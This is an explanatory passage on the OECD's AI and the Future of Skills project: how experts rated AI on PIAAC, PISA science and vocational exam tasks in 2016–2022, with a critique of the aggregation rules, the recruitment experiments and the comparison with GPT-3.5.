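# The OECD's "AI and the Future of Skills" volumes (2021 and 2023): methods and findings

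## The 2016 pilot and Volume 1: choosing tests on which to compare AI with people

The AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project compares what artificial intelligence can do with what people can do. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that collects comparable statistics and advises governments. The OECD's education research arm, the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), launched the project in 2019, three years after a pilot study. Two books set out the methods. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) reviews the human abilities and tests the project could choose from, and *Volume 2* (2023) describes what happened when computer scientists rated AI on some of those tests. Psychologists advised on skills and tests.

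The project took its model from economics. In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, the project analyst Mila Staneva compares the measures it hoped to build with figures for growth, inflation and unemployment. A minister can act on an inflation rate without knowing how statisticians calculate it. No similar measures existed for AI, and the best-known estimates were of which jobs could be automated. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and then used nine variables from an American database of occupations to predict the answer for about 700. The OECD objects in Volume 1 that those researchers worked from one-line descriptions of tasks. They also had to judge entire jobs, which requires knowledge of both AI and job design, and no expert has both. Test questions are much more concrete, because the rater sees everything the machine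 would have to read.

Staneva lists four criteria for the measures, on top of the usual demands that they be valid, reliable and fair:

- Understandable: a set of five to ten measures, each with a few levels that describe in words what AI can do.
- Comprehensive: coverage of every aspect of AI that matters for its large-scale effects.
- Repeatable: standardised instruments, and a standing process for consulting experts, so that the OECD can take the measurement again as AI changes.
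- Policy relevant: a comparison with human abilities, from which governments can draw conclusions about work and education.

To cover everything with only five to ten numbers, Staneva proposes building each measure from many components, which interested readers can also use separately. The last criterion, comparison with people, probably did most to shape the early work. Such a comparison requires data on how people score, and the OECD already ran two large tests that collected it.

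### PIAAC and PISA

The Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after its parent programme, tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. Its first cycle, from 2011 to 2018, tested about 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies. PIAAC puts questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's place depends on the share of people who answer it correctly, and a person's on the number and difficulty of the questions they get right. For literacy and numeracy, the OECD divides the scale into six proficiency levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5.

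Someone in the middle of a level solves about 67% of the questions at that level. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, a 2023 study that used the same test, reports that in literacy an adult in the middle of Level 2 gets 92% of Level 1 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions right. In the OECD countries that took part, 54% of adults scored below Level 3 in literacy, 35% at Level 3 and 10% above it.

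The literacy test has 57 questions on material such as job advertisements, web pages and e-mails. In an easy question, the reader finds a single fact in a short text. One Level 2 question shows a newspaper article on a financial topic with two bar charts that rank ten countries. To name two countries whose values fall within a given range, the reader has to choose the right chart and read the bars, but can ignore the article. Hard questions, at Levels 4 and 5, use long texts in which wrong information is as prominent as the right information, and the reader has to make inferences or use background knowledge.

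The numeracy test has 56 questions. The easy ones take a single step, such as counting or understanding a simple percentage. In one Level 2 question, test-takers see a salesperson's log of her work mileage and calculate what her employer owes her for the last trip, which is the number of miles times the rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount. Hard questions combine several kinds of mathematics, such as statistics and spatial relationships, and present the information abstractly or embed it in a longer text.

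The third domain, problem solving with computers, covers practical tasks that require finding and using information through computers and networks, according to *Program for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC)*, a page by NCES, the American government's education statistics agency.

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, has a similar design. Its scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. When PISA first tested science in detail, in 2006, about two-thirds of students in OECD countries scored between 400 and 600. The science scale has six levels. Questions at Levels 1 and 2 ask students to recall simple facts or apply common scientific knowledge. At Levels 5 and 6, students have to explain phenomena with conceptual models or work out which hypothesis a study tests. The pilot used only PIAAC, and the project did not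 start using PISA until 2022.

### The 2016 pilot

Stuart Elliott, who went on to lead AIFS, reported the pilot in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017). In May 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days at the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, to go through the PIAAC questions, which they had received in advance. Social scientists and other computer scientists had recommended the participants, whose fields ranged from language processing and computer vision to commonsense reasoning. For each question, they answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could solve it.

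Nobody had built a machine to take PIAAC, so the raters had to imagine one. Under the instructions, the machine had to use current techniques, meaning ones that the research literature already covered adequately, and a team had to be able to adapt them to the test within one year for no more than USD 1 million. A Yes therefore meant that a funded team could probably get a machine to answer the question within a year, which is a weaker claim than that a machine could already answer it.

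The answer "Maybe" was hard to interpret because, as discussion revealed, some experts used it to express real doubt and others to express a hesitant Yes. When comparing these ratings with later ones, the OECD drops the Maybes and counts a question as solvable if most of the remaining votes are Yes (the majority rule). With 11 raters and a few Maybes, one or two people can decide whether a question counts as solvable.

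By that rule, AI could solve 55% of the literacy questions. The average adult solves 90% of the questions at Level 1 and below, 68% at Level 2, 43% at Level 3 and 20% above Level 3. Weighted by the number of questions at each level, that is roughly half of all the literacy questions. The experts' ratings therefore imply that a purpose-built system in 2016 would have done about as well on the literacy test as the average adult, or slightly better.

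The OECD later summarised the ratings in all three domains as similar to the performance of adults at Level 2, and noted that more than half of adults score at or below that level. This is the main result for problem solving, which the project never rated again. The Level 2 summary fits numeracy less well. The OECD reports how many percentage points the numeracy scores fell when experts repeated the exercise in 2021 and 2022. Adding those points back to the later scores implies that, by the 2016 majority rating, AI could solve about 79% of Level 3 questions and about 75% of those at Level 4 and above. An adult in the middle of Level 3 would solve only 67% of the Level 3 questions. Elliott tried several ways of combining the ratings, and the choice among them may explain why these figures don't match the summary. There were also only six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, so the 75%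 could rest on three questions out of four.

The pilot also looked ahead. The forecasts in the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* are for 2026, ten years on, and they come from only three of the computer scientists. This matters because the most quoted result of the study seems to depend on them. Elliott combined the ratings with PIAAC's data on what people do at work and sorted the workers of OECD countries into three groups:

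| Workers in OECD countries | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the PIAAC skills daily, at a level computers are "close to reproducing" | 62% |
| Use them daily, at a clearly higher level than computers | 13% |
| Do not use them daily | 25% |

In Elliott's 62% figure, "close to reproducing" almost certainly includes ten years of progress that three experts projected. The OECD's *The Future of Skills* (2018), a note for the G20 group of large economies, cites Elliott for two separate figures. About 30% of the workforce had general cognitive skills at or below the level of computers in 2016, and the experts' projections would raise that share to between 60% and 70% by 2026. Volume 1 also describes the breakdown in terms of "projected" capabilities. Elliott's wording allows for this reading, but in the foreword to his report Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, presented the forecast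 as a current fact, writing that two-thirds of workers were using these skills at a level on a par with computers.

Elliott acknowledged other limits of the study. It covered one set of skills, while most jobs also need some mix of common sense, vision, movement and dealing with people. It also left out adoption, which often takes a decade or more after a technique works in the laboratory and sometimes never happens. He still concluded that more schooling of the usual kind would not put most workers ahead of computers, because no country's education system brings the vast majority of adults above the level that computers were close to reproducing. This argument also relies on the projected level of computer performance, so it is only as reliable as that projection.

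### Volume 1 and its three sources of tests

If literacy and numeracy are a small part of what people do at work, the next step is to test AI on the rest. CERI brought psychologists and computer scientists together online on 5 and 6 October 2020 to discuss how to do this. Volume 1 came out of that meeting. It has 18 chapters by the invited experts, plus an opening and a closing chapter by OECD staff, and contains no ratings of AI. The psychologists presented classifications of human skills and the tests that go with them, and the computer scientists explained how their field evaluates machines.

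The closing chapter groups the proposals by three sources of tests. The first is tests of single human skills, such as PIAAC. The second is the evaluations that AI researchers run on their own systems, usually with a fixed set of tasks and a public table of scores. The third is real-world tasks that require several abilities at once, such as the practical exams people take to enter an occupation.

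Psychology offered tests of far more than school subjects. Patrick Kyllonen surveyed the standard classifications of cognitive ability. Psychologists derive these with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. They take each group as a sign of a broad ability, such as memory or visual perception. Anita Woolley wrote about collective intelligence, the ability of a group to do well on a wide range of tasks. Her examples include brainstorming, a shared sudoku and a negotiation game, and she suggested that such tasks could also measure the social intelligence of machines. For real-world tasks, Britta Rüschoff presented examinations from German vocational training, in which future manufacturing technicians work from a technical drawing.

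The most unexpected proposals concerned skills that nobody tests in adults, such as finding the way across a cluttered room or remembering where an object was a minute ago. Every healthy adult has these skills, so an employer would learn nothing from testing for them. AI systems may lack them, as may animals and small children, for whom researchers have developed tests. Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Matthew Crosby wrote their chapter about this kind of common sense at work, including navigation, handling objects and social interaction, and about using tasks from psychology to test machines on it. Of all the proposals in the volume, this one departs furthest from the pilot, because anyone taking PIAAC is assumed to have these abilities.

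### Does a right answer mean the same thing for a machine?

The main objection to using human tests on AI is that they were designed for humans. Someone who correctly works out the reimbursement from the salesperson's logbook has read a table, picked the right row, multiplied and added. An examiner can fairly expect that person to manage an electricity bill too, because people who get one such question right tend to get similar ones right. Test designers need this regularity to place someone on a scale after a few dozen answers. A program trained on thousands of travel logs may give the same correct sum but fail when two columns are swapped. Computer scientists call this overfitting, and an examiner cannot detect it from the correct answer alone.

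The OECD records that when experts discussed the logbook question in a later round, some thought a system could learn to solve it from enough similar tables. Others replied that one could infer little from this about the rest of the numeracy test. One optimist proposed a set of specialised systems, one for each type of question, but even these could fail if the tasks changed slightly.

A test can also understate AI's numeracy. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* describes a numeracy question that shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks how many there are. Most adults find it easy, and counting is easy for a machine. Yet the experts gave AI their lowest rating on this question, because the packaging hides so much of the bottles that a machine would not recognise many of them. The low rating therefore reflects AI's difficulty in recognising objects rather than its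 numeracy.

The overfitting objection applies more strongly to the pilot's ratings than to human tests in general. Some computer scientists like school tests because they are hard to fake over their whole range. Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni, whom the OECD cites in Volume 2, argued in 2016 that such tests are easy to understand and score, and that they go from simple tasks to ones that demand a deep understanding of the world. A system that had never seen PIAAC and solved most of its 113 varied literacy and numeracy questions would be difficult to dismiss as a trick. But the pilot's ratings were of a system that a team had spent a year and up to a million dollars adapting to the test, and overfitting is most likely under those conditions.

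Volume 1 therefore proposes combining several kinds of test. Human tests allow comparison with people, evaluations from AI research cover abilities that human tests leave out, such as recognising objects, and real-world tasks show whether the separate abilities work together. This would help a good deal with the bottles question, because low scores on both that question and a test of object recognition would suggest that vision was the problem. Overfitting is harder to deal with, since it also affects AI researchers' own tests, and a system that has overfitted to several tests will have misleading scores on all of them. The better remedy is to give the system new questions of the same kind, but this requires a system that someone can run. The project later came to rely more on direct results of this kind.

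In 2021 the OECD still expected to assess AI across the full range of human capabilities in 2022 and 2023. Instead, it spent 2021 and 2022 trying out methods. The first expert ratings from these trials, collected in December 2021, were again of AI's performance on PIAAC.

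## Literacy and numeracy: what experts said AI could do in 2021 and 2022

Eleven computer scientists, six of whom had also been in the pilot, took part in the December 2021 round. They rated AI on PIAAC's 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions and left out problem solving. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* gives the full account, and Staneva summarises it in Volume 2.

The experts received the questions a week in advance and had two weeks to complete an online survey. For each question, they rated how confident they were that AI could do the task: 0% (No), 25%, 50% (Maybe), 75% or 100% (Yes). They could also answer "Don't know". The finer scale addressed the ambiguity of "Maybe" in the pilot. The imagined budget and deadline were the same as in the pilot, but the experts now had to imagine two systems, one for each test.

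### Pooling opinions by discussion and by arithmetic

Baret, Révai and colleagues, in their chapter of Volume 2, call the two basic ways of combining expert opinions behavioural and mathematical. In the behavioural approach, experts talk until they agree. People who know little about a question can defer to someone who knows more, but they may also defer to whoever is most forceful. In the mathematical approach, experts answer separately and the organisers average the answers. Random errors partly cancel out and nobody can dominate, but a guess counts as much as an informed judgement unless the organisers weight the answers.

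The Delphi method combines the two. Experts answer a survey alone and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, ideally until they agree. The OECD modified the method by letting its 11 experts talk to one another. They could e-mail each other while rating, and ten days after the survey they met online for four hours, each with a handout showing their own ratings next to the group average. The OECD wanted them to talk because no single expert can follow all of AI research, and one might know of a relevant system that the others did not.

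After the meeting, the experts could reopen the survey and change their ratings, but none did. Baret and colleagues suggest this was because the survey was long and the experts had already explained in the meeting how they would now answer. Revision is a central step of the Delphi method, and without it the published percentages largely reflect what the experts thought before they heard each other's arguments.

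### The majority rule and the average rule

The OECD also had to turn the ratings of each question into a score for AI. In an invented example, two experts rate a question 100%, three 75%, one 50%, two 25% and two 0%, and one answers "don't know". Under the majority rule, which the OECD used for PIAAC, 75% and 100% both count as Yes, 0% and 25% both count as No, and the 50% and "don't know" answers are excluded. The question gets five Yes votes and four No votes, so it counts as solvable. AI's score on the test is the share of questions that count as solvable, excluding those without a majority. Under the average rule, the example question scores 52.5%, the mean of the ten percentages, and the test score is the mean over all questions.

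Suppose one expert switches from 75% to 25%. The average falls slightly, to 47.5%, but the vote becomes four to five, so the question no longer counts as solvable. PIAAC has only six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, so one such switch can move AI's score at that level by 17 points or more.

The average rule is steadier, but it can hide disagreement. If five experts answer with a firm Yes and five with a firm No, the average is 50%, which looks like a middling performance even though none of the ten expects one.

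### Literacy: from 55% to 80%

By the majority rule, AI could solve 80% of the literacy questions in 2021, up from 55% in 2016. The score rose at every difficulty level where it was not already 100%.

| Difficulty of question | Literacy, 2016 | Literacy, 2021 | Numeracy, 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 63% |
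| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The experts largely agreed about literacy. On an average question, 78% of those who voted Yes or No were on the same side, although a fifth of all answers were Maybe or Don't know. The experts judged that AI could solve 94% of the questions that ask the reader to find information in a text, 71% of those that involve connecting different parts of a text, and 44% of those that call for evaluating or reflecting on it. The average adult solves 57%, 43% and 37% of these questions, respectively.

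A rise since 2016 is unsurprising, because in 2018 researchers introduced large language models, such as GPT and BERT, which learn from huge amounts of text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. A change in the panel could also have raised the score, so the OECD looked separately at the six people who rated both times. Their majority score rose even more, from 48% to 85%, and five of the six gave higher ratings on average. The sixth, Vasile Rus, gave lower ratings because he now had a more general system in mind. The statistical evidence is weak because there were so few raters. The OECD calls the difference between the two full panels significant at p = 0.08, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The rise itself is hard to doubt, but 25 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

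Like Rus, other experts wondered how general the system should be. Some thought that "shallow" processing would be enough for certain questions, for example by picking the passage whose wording most resembles the question. Others assumed a system that interprets meaning, and rated AI lower. Despite this difference, the experts still reached a clear majority on most literacy questions, but they were split on numeracy.

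### Numeracy: an apparent fall

About two-thirds of the numeracy questions counted as solvable by AI, down 14 percentage points from 2016. Staneva puts the drop at 16 points at Level 3 (19 in the companion report) and 35 points at Level 4 and above. In the later rating, experts reached a majority on only five questions at Level 4 and above, and two of those counted as solvable. If the pilot's score at that level was three out of four, the 35-point drop reflects a difference of one solvable question.

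The OECD calls the fall implausible, and the experts' discussion suggested that AI's numeracy had changed little. By the majority vote of the six experts who rated AI both times, its score at Level 3 rose instead, from 54% to 93%. Ken Forbus's average rating rose from 51% to 98%, while Rus's fell from 70% to 2%. Changes that large in one person's ratings probably reflect how he understood the task more than five years of research.

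Of the 15 people who eventually rated numeracy, five were negative about almost every question, with averages between 0% and 20%, and four were mostly positive, with averages between 80% and 100%. (The OECD's counts of these two groups vary slightly between chapters.) Staneva measures the spread by the standard deviation of the experts' averages, which is roughly how far a typical expert's average is from the group's mean. It would be about 50 points if half the panel had answered 0% to everything and the other half 100%. The standard deviation for numeracy was 22.3 points in 2016 and 35.1 in December 2021, while for literacy it never exceeded 17.3.

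Majorities were correspondingly small. On an average question, 62% of the voters were in the majority, and only 18 of the 56 questions reached a two-thirds majority. Yet the experts gave fewer uncertain answers than in literacy (12% compared with 20%). Since they were confident but still disagreed, they may well have interpreted the questions differently.

The meeting showed that the optimists had treated each question as a separate task for which a team could train a system, while the pessimists had in mind one system that could handle all the tables, maps, pictures and texts in the test, along with similar questions outside it. This difference mattered more for numeracy because the numeracy test mixes more formats than the literacy test. Both groups agreed that a set of narrow systems could pass the test and that AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. The instructions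 had asked for a single system, so the pessimists were arguably following them more closely. The score of two-thirds therefore depends heavily on how many optimists and pessimists happened to be on the panel.

### The four specialists

To settle the matter, the OECD revised the instructions and recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, who re-rated numeracy in September 2022. They received a description of the skills the test measures and nine sample questions. Before giving their ratings, they had to sketch one system for the whole test. The OECD also replaced the budget of USD 1 million with that of a major commercial project, and let the experts assume small changes of format so that AI would not fail a question just because it had to click on the answer.

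The new instructions removed the confusion about scope, but the ratings still diverged. One specialist rated AI very low, one mostly high and two in between, and the standard deviation was 24.0 points. The four largely agreed about the state of the field but differed about whether to count progress they expected within a year. Google had recently released Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical text, which scored 57% on Poland's national maths exam, about the average human result. AI laboratories were also working on models that could process images as well as text. Three of the specialists reasoned that, at this pace, a development project would succeed in less than a year, and the instructions allowed for such a project. The fourth also expected AI to solve the test within a year, but he rated the existing techniques, which could not yet do so.

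The OECD pooled these ratings with those of the original 11 experts, so the published numeracy score combines ratings made under different instructions and nine months apart, in a fast-moving field. The two panels reached similar totals, which the OECD takes as a sign that neither the new instructions nor the specialists' expertise made much difference. But the panels were so small and divided that the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

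### Does AI outperform 90% of adults?

In its summary of the study, the OECD states that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The overall scores behind the claim are these:

| Share of questions solved | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by majority rule | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Adult at Level 2 | 41% | 52% |
| Adult at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
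| Adult at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

On literacy questions up to Level 3, AI scored about as well as a Level 3 adult. Since 54% of adults are below that level, 35% are at it and 10% are above it, the OECD's 90% figure includes adults at the same level as AI. It would be more accurate to say that AI was ahead of about half of adults and roughly level with another third. AI's overall score of 80% was higher than the Level 3 adult's 67%, but most of the difference comes from the hardest questions, seven out of ten of which counted as solvable.

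The same way of counting affects the OECD's estimate that 59% of the workforce uses literacy every day with skills at or below AI's level. That figure combines daily users at Level 3 (27% of all workers) with those below it (32%).

In numeracy, 57% of adults are at Level 2 or below, and 88% are at Level 3 or below. The upper figure therefore includes all Level 3 adults among those AI outperforms. The totals in the table don't support this, since AI's 66% is well above the score of a Level 2 adult but below the 74% of a Level 3 adult. Even the OECD's most generous calculation, which counts each Maybe as half a Yes, gives AI only 73%. The evidence for placing AI at Level 3 comes from the harder questions, where its scores matched those of Level 3 adults. On the easiest questions, AI scored 67%, while a Level 2 adult scores 89%. Adults at every level do best on easy questions, but AI's scores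 vary less with difficulty, so they don't correspond neatly to any adult level.

In these comparisons, Staneva also treats two different quantities as comparable. An adult's 67% is a chance of success, estimated from real answers. AI's 80% is the share of questions on which Yes votes outnumbered No votes. If every expert had answered 75% to every question, the majority rule would give AI a perfect score, although the experts would expect it to fail a quarter of the test. The average rule would give 75%, which is closer to a chance of success if experts who say 75% are right about three-quarters of the time. The study did not run a real system on PIAAC to check. The comparisons can probably distinguish strong performance from weak, but they can't support fine distinctions between AI and groups of adults.

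All the shares above come from PIAAC's first cycle, but newer data on adults make little difference. In the second cycle, held in 2023, 30.9% of adults scored at Level 3 in literacy and 11.7% scored above it, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. That leaves about 57% below Level 3, so the claim of 90% would become 88%. Part of this shift may come from changes in the survey. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* explains that the new literacy test includes more digital texts, and that a short "doorstep interview" now covers people who don't speak the language of the test. Among the 27 countries and economies in both cycles, average numeracy rose in eight and fell in seven, so there is no reason to expect a large change in the numeracy range either.

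### The forecast for 2026

The 11 experts also rated every question for 2026. By majority vote, they expected AI to solve 100% of both tests by then. The four specialists each gave one rating for the numeracy test as a whole, with the same result. The OECD had shortened the pilot's ten-year horizon to five years because researchers are used to projecting their work three to five years ahead when they apply for grants.

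The experts based their literacy forecast on recent advances in language processing and the heavy investment in it. Their forecast for numeracy was bolder. When researchers released MATH, a set of 12,500 difficult problems, in 2021, the large language models they tried solved less than 7% of them. But the experts did not think PIAAC's numeracy questions were inherently harder for AI than the literacy questions. They thought AI had lagged in numeracy because such tasks had few commercial uses and so attracted little research. That was changing, as researchers now had large sets of maths problems on which to train and test their systems, were adapting language models to mathematics, and were paying more attention to models that combine text and images.

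Earlier forecasts for 2026 were more cautious. In the pilot, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser expected AI to solve 91% of literacy questions at Level 3 and 80% of the harder ones. For numeracy, they expected 86% and 40%. All three were also on the 2021 panel, but the majority result does not show whether they had changed their minds, because the forecast would still have been 100% if five of the 11 experts had answered No to every question.

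The experts disagreed about what it would take. The optimists thought that a budget of more than USD 10 million would be enough to build a system that could master the literacy test. The pessimists replied that the main obstacle was research rather than money, because a general system for such tasks would require major advances. In 2026, the optimists would count a collection of narrow systems that passed both tests as a success, while the pessimists would require one system per test that could also answer similar questions from outside it.

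## School science questions and job tasks: the other ratings of 2022

A larger panel would have made the numeracy scores depend less on who was on it, so in 2022 the OECD used science questions from PISA to test whether it could recruit one and whether the ratings would differ. That year it also asked experts about practical tasks from vocational examinations, such as welding a joint or moving a patient.

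### More experts, similar answers

The science trial used 20 questions that the OECD had published from the 2006 and 2015 editions of PISA, on topics such as nutrition, disease control and climate change. The questions are mostly text, though some include pictures, graphs or tables. Like the four numeracy specialists, the raters first sketched a single system for the whole test and then stated how confident they were that the system could answer each question.

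Twelve core experts rated the questions and discussed the results, following the modified Delphi method. The new raters only completed an online survey. They had a month to do it and had no contact with one another.

Finding these people took a lot of work. Baret and colleagues describe how the project listed 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries, 119 of them on the recommendation of core experts, and also approached 19 graduate students. Only 44 of the 170 replied with interest to the first e-mail. The OECD then divided these 44 at random into four groups of 11, each with a different offer for completing the survey:

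- EUR 800
- co-authorship of a future report
- both
- neither

Offering both money and co-authorship worked best. More than half of the 11 people offered only money completed the survey (at least six), but fewer than one in five of the 11 offered only co-authorship did (at most two). The response was also low among those offered nothing. Eighteen of the 44 people finished, at least 12 of them from the two groups offered money. Money raised the response both with and without co-authorship, but the groups are too small to show how much more effective it was. Those who finished most often cited interest in the questions as their motive, though the experiment suggests that the fee mattered more than their answers implied. For ethical reasons, the OECD eventually gave every respondent both the EUR 800 and co-authorship.

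The graduate students, who had been promised EUR 250, were much easier to recruit, and 15 of the 19 took part. In all, the OECD approached 189 people to get 33 new raters.

Staneva reports the results under the average rule, as the mean confidence of each group:

| Difficulty of question | 12 core experts | 33 new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
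| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

Both groups were less confident about harder questions, and raters disagreed about as much in the new group as in the old one. Staneva concludes that more experts "do not add value to the results". Recruitment was slow and people wanted to be paid, so the project decided to keep working with small groups it already knew.

Statistically, extra raters should add little precision. In literacy and science, the standard deviation of the experts' averages was between 14.5 and 17.3 points. If raters are a random sample of the field, the typical error of a group's mean is that figure divided by the square root of the number of raters, or four to five points for 12 people and about three for 33. Almost tripling the panel therefore reduces the typical error by one or two points. It does not reduce errors that all the raters share, such as a common misreading of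 the instructions.

But the results are less alike than Staneva's conclusion implies. The new raters were less confident at every level, and the gap grew from five points on easy questions to 11 on hard ones. On the hard questions, the core experts thought on average that AI would more likely succeed than fail, while the new raters thought the opposite. The new raters were also not very independent of the core experts, who had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced scientists and helped to find the students. Twelve of the 37 outside co-authors of Staneva's chapter, most of whom were probably new raters, work at the Universitat Politècnica de València. A panel recruited this way can't show what the wider field would have answered.

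The argument from cost is stronger. Even if the students received only their EUR 250, the fees came to about EUR 18,000 for one round on 20 questions, and the OECD wanted to repeat its measurements every two to five years on several tests. Researchers in industry might have cost even more, and many were reluctant to take part because of business secrecy. The OECD considered giving each rater only some of the questions, but that would have required an even larger panel. It also could not send each question to the right specialist, because many questions require knowledge of both language processing and computer vision.

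### Checking the experts against GPT-3.5

In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to run OpenAI's language models on PISA questions, including 16 science questions that the experts had also rated. Staneva compares the experts' ratings with the results of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had released this model in March 2022, before the experts did their rating, and later used it in the first version of ChatGPT.

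GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16 questions, including all of those at Levels 1 and 2. With 50% confidence as the cut-off, the experts' mean ratings compare with its answers as follows:

| | Experts expected success | Experts expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 solved the question | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 failed | 2 | 2 |

Staneva concludes that experts, although uncertain about many things, can correctly assess the current state of AI. The experts classed 13 of the 16 questions correctly, only one more than someone would get by calling them all solvable without seeing them. They marked three questions as unsolvable, and two of these were among the four that AI failed. Someone who marked three questions at random would catch at least two of the four failures about one time in seven.

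In the experts' defence, Staneva points out that their ratings for the three misjudged questions were fairly close to 50%: 47% for the one that GPT-3.5 solved, and 55% and 62% for the two that it did not. So the experts as a group were unsure about these questions. However, 16 questions with only four failures can't establish that their ratings were accurate.

The comparison also involves two different systems. The experts rated an imagined system that a large commercial project had adapted to the test, while GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had prepared for PISA. Its failures therefore don't prove the experts wrong, because an adapted version might have succeeded. Its successes are more informative, since a system built for the test should manage whatever an unprepared one can. They make the experts look somewhat too cautious, as their mean confidence over all 20 questions was 61%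 and the unprepared model solved 75% of the 16. However, the questions had been public for years, so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them in training. These 16 may also have been easier than most, as the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that the model solved only 66% of a wider set of PISA science questions.

### Thirteen tasks from vocational examinations

For the other ratings of 2022, the OECD used exams that people take to enter an occupation. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman explain why in Volume 2. A machine's success on a literacy test may not carry over to other reading tasks. Judging whether a machine can weld from its performance on a welding exam requires less inference. Examiners choose the tasks by studying what workers in the occupation do most often and what matters most. The pass mark shows the minimum that a new worker must be able to do.

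The OECD selected 13 tasks, six from German exams and seven from American ones. They cover six occupations: metalworker, cosmetologist, office assistant, dental assistant, nurse and technical product designer. The nurse has to move a stroke patient, paralysed on the right side, from a bed to a wheelchair and back, and explain the procedure to the patient. The office assistant analyses complaint data and e-mails a manager the results and some proposed solutions. One of the dental assistant's tasks is purely written and involves filling in a table with the groups of teeth in children and adults.

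Thirteen tasks are a tiny sample of what people do at work. Exams, the source of these tasks, are less common for managers, salespeople and farm workers, and they concentrate on the technical side of a job. Staneva and colleagues cite a review of assessment in German vocational training, in which 60% of the instruments tested occupation-specific skills and only 9% tested social skills.

In July 2022, 12 experts rated the tasks. Kalamova describes the procedure and results in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. The experts had a week to complete the online survey and met a week later for a three-hour discussion with two organisational psychologists. They used the same confidence scale as for PIAAC. They were to judge whether AI or a robot could deliver the same final product as a person, by whatever steps, and could assume that someone had converted the materials into a form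 convenient for a machine. This time there was no budget limit, and Baret and colleagues report that the experts could imagine any amount of development work that relied on established techniques.

Mean confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. The dental assistant's tasks received notably high ratings, which Kalamova attributes to AI's strength in retrieving information. Tasks that required precise handwork or advanced reasoning received low ratings.

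At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer, Yes or No, on nine of the tasks. These majorities thought AI could fully carry out four of the tasks but not yet the other five. Kalamova calls this "full consensus", although up to five experts could disagree under this threshold. The experts reached no majority on the remaining four tasks: giving a manicure, making a weld, creating a computer model of a solid object and analysing complaints.

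### Language and handwork

The experts also marked which steps of each task AI could carry out independently. These answers are more informative than the ratings of whole tasks, because almost every task mixes easy and hard steps. In general, the experts rated physical steps lower than those involving language or reasoning, but both kinds ranged from easy to hard:

| | Most experts said AI could do it | Moderate challenge | Fewer than five experts said AI could do it |
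|---|---|---|---|
| Language and reasoning | Retrieve technical terms; use correct grammar and spelling | Write concisely and suitably for the reader; document work steps | Turn knowledge into a product design; communicate with patients; present new ideas |
| Physical work | Select the right materials; keep the workplace clean | Apply manicure techniques; assemble technical parts | Place rods in a client's hair; remove rough edges from metal parts |

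In the discussion, experts said that what a robot can do depends largely on the setting. A robot can weld in a car factory because engineers have arranged everything around it, but it would struggle in a home, where objects lie in unpredictable places. Even picking an object out of a cluttered space remained hard, as did handling soft materials such as hair and working under time pressure. Some experts also worried about safety when a robot has to touch a person.

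A machine may also manage the steps of a task but fail at the whole. The experts thought AI could handle the physical side of a manicure, yet their mean confidence for the entire task was only 35%. They pointed out that errors accumulate when each step depends on the previous one. For example, a robot that gets each step right nine times out of ten will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time.

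Four of the 12 experts specialised in robotics: Guillaume Avrin, Tony Cohn, Elena Messina and Tadahiro Taniguchi. On average they were more confident than the other eight, which could mean that they knew of robots that their colleagues did not. Kalamova warns against reading much into this, and two individuals could account for much of the difference. Avrin had the highest average (73%), and José Hernández-Orallo, who was not in the robotics group, had the lowest (30%). The other ten averaged between 40% and 60%. If all ten had averaged 50%, Avrin and Hernández-Orallo alone would have put the robotics group about eight points ahead.

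The specialists did think that robots could do much of the physical work in the metalworking and product design tasks. But they shared the others' doubts about moving the patient and chemical waving, in which a cosmetologist winds hair around rods and treats it to make it curl. Even they found it hard to match tasks with existing robots when they did not know the trade.

### Did short descriptions make tasks look easy?

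The exam materials ranged from a line or two to detailed instructions with drawings. Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings. For example, the manicure task had a short description and a rating of 35%, while chemical waving had a long description and a rating of 19%.

Kalamova offers two explanations. A short description can hide the difficulties, or the tasks with short descriptions may have been simpler. A manicure seems less risky than applying chemicals to someone's head. On the other hand, the description of the computer modelling task did not specify the object, so a rater could have been thinking of a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what a task involved. The July data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because every expert saw the same version of each task. To test them, the OECD would have had to give half the experts a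 long description of a task and the other half a short description of the same task.

Because the descriptions were so vague, experts again made different assumptions about how general the machine would be, and also about the surroundings it would work in.

### The second attempt, with capability scales

In September 2022 the OECD tried asking experts to judge the abilities that a task requires, rather than whether AI could do the task. It kept nine of the 13 tasks, leaving out the written ones and those with very little description, and added videos of people at work.

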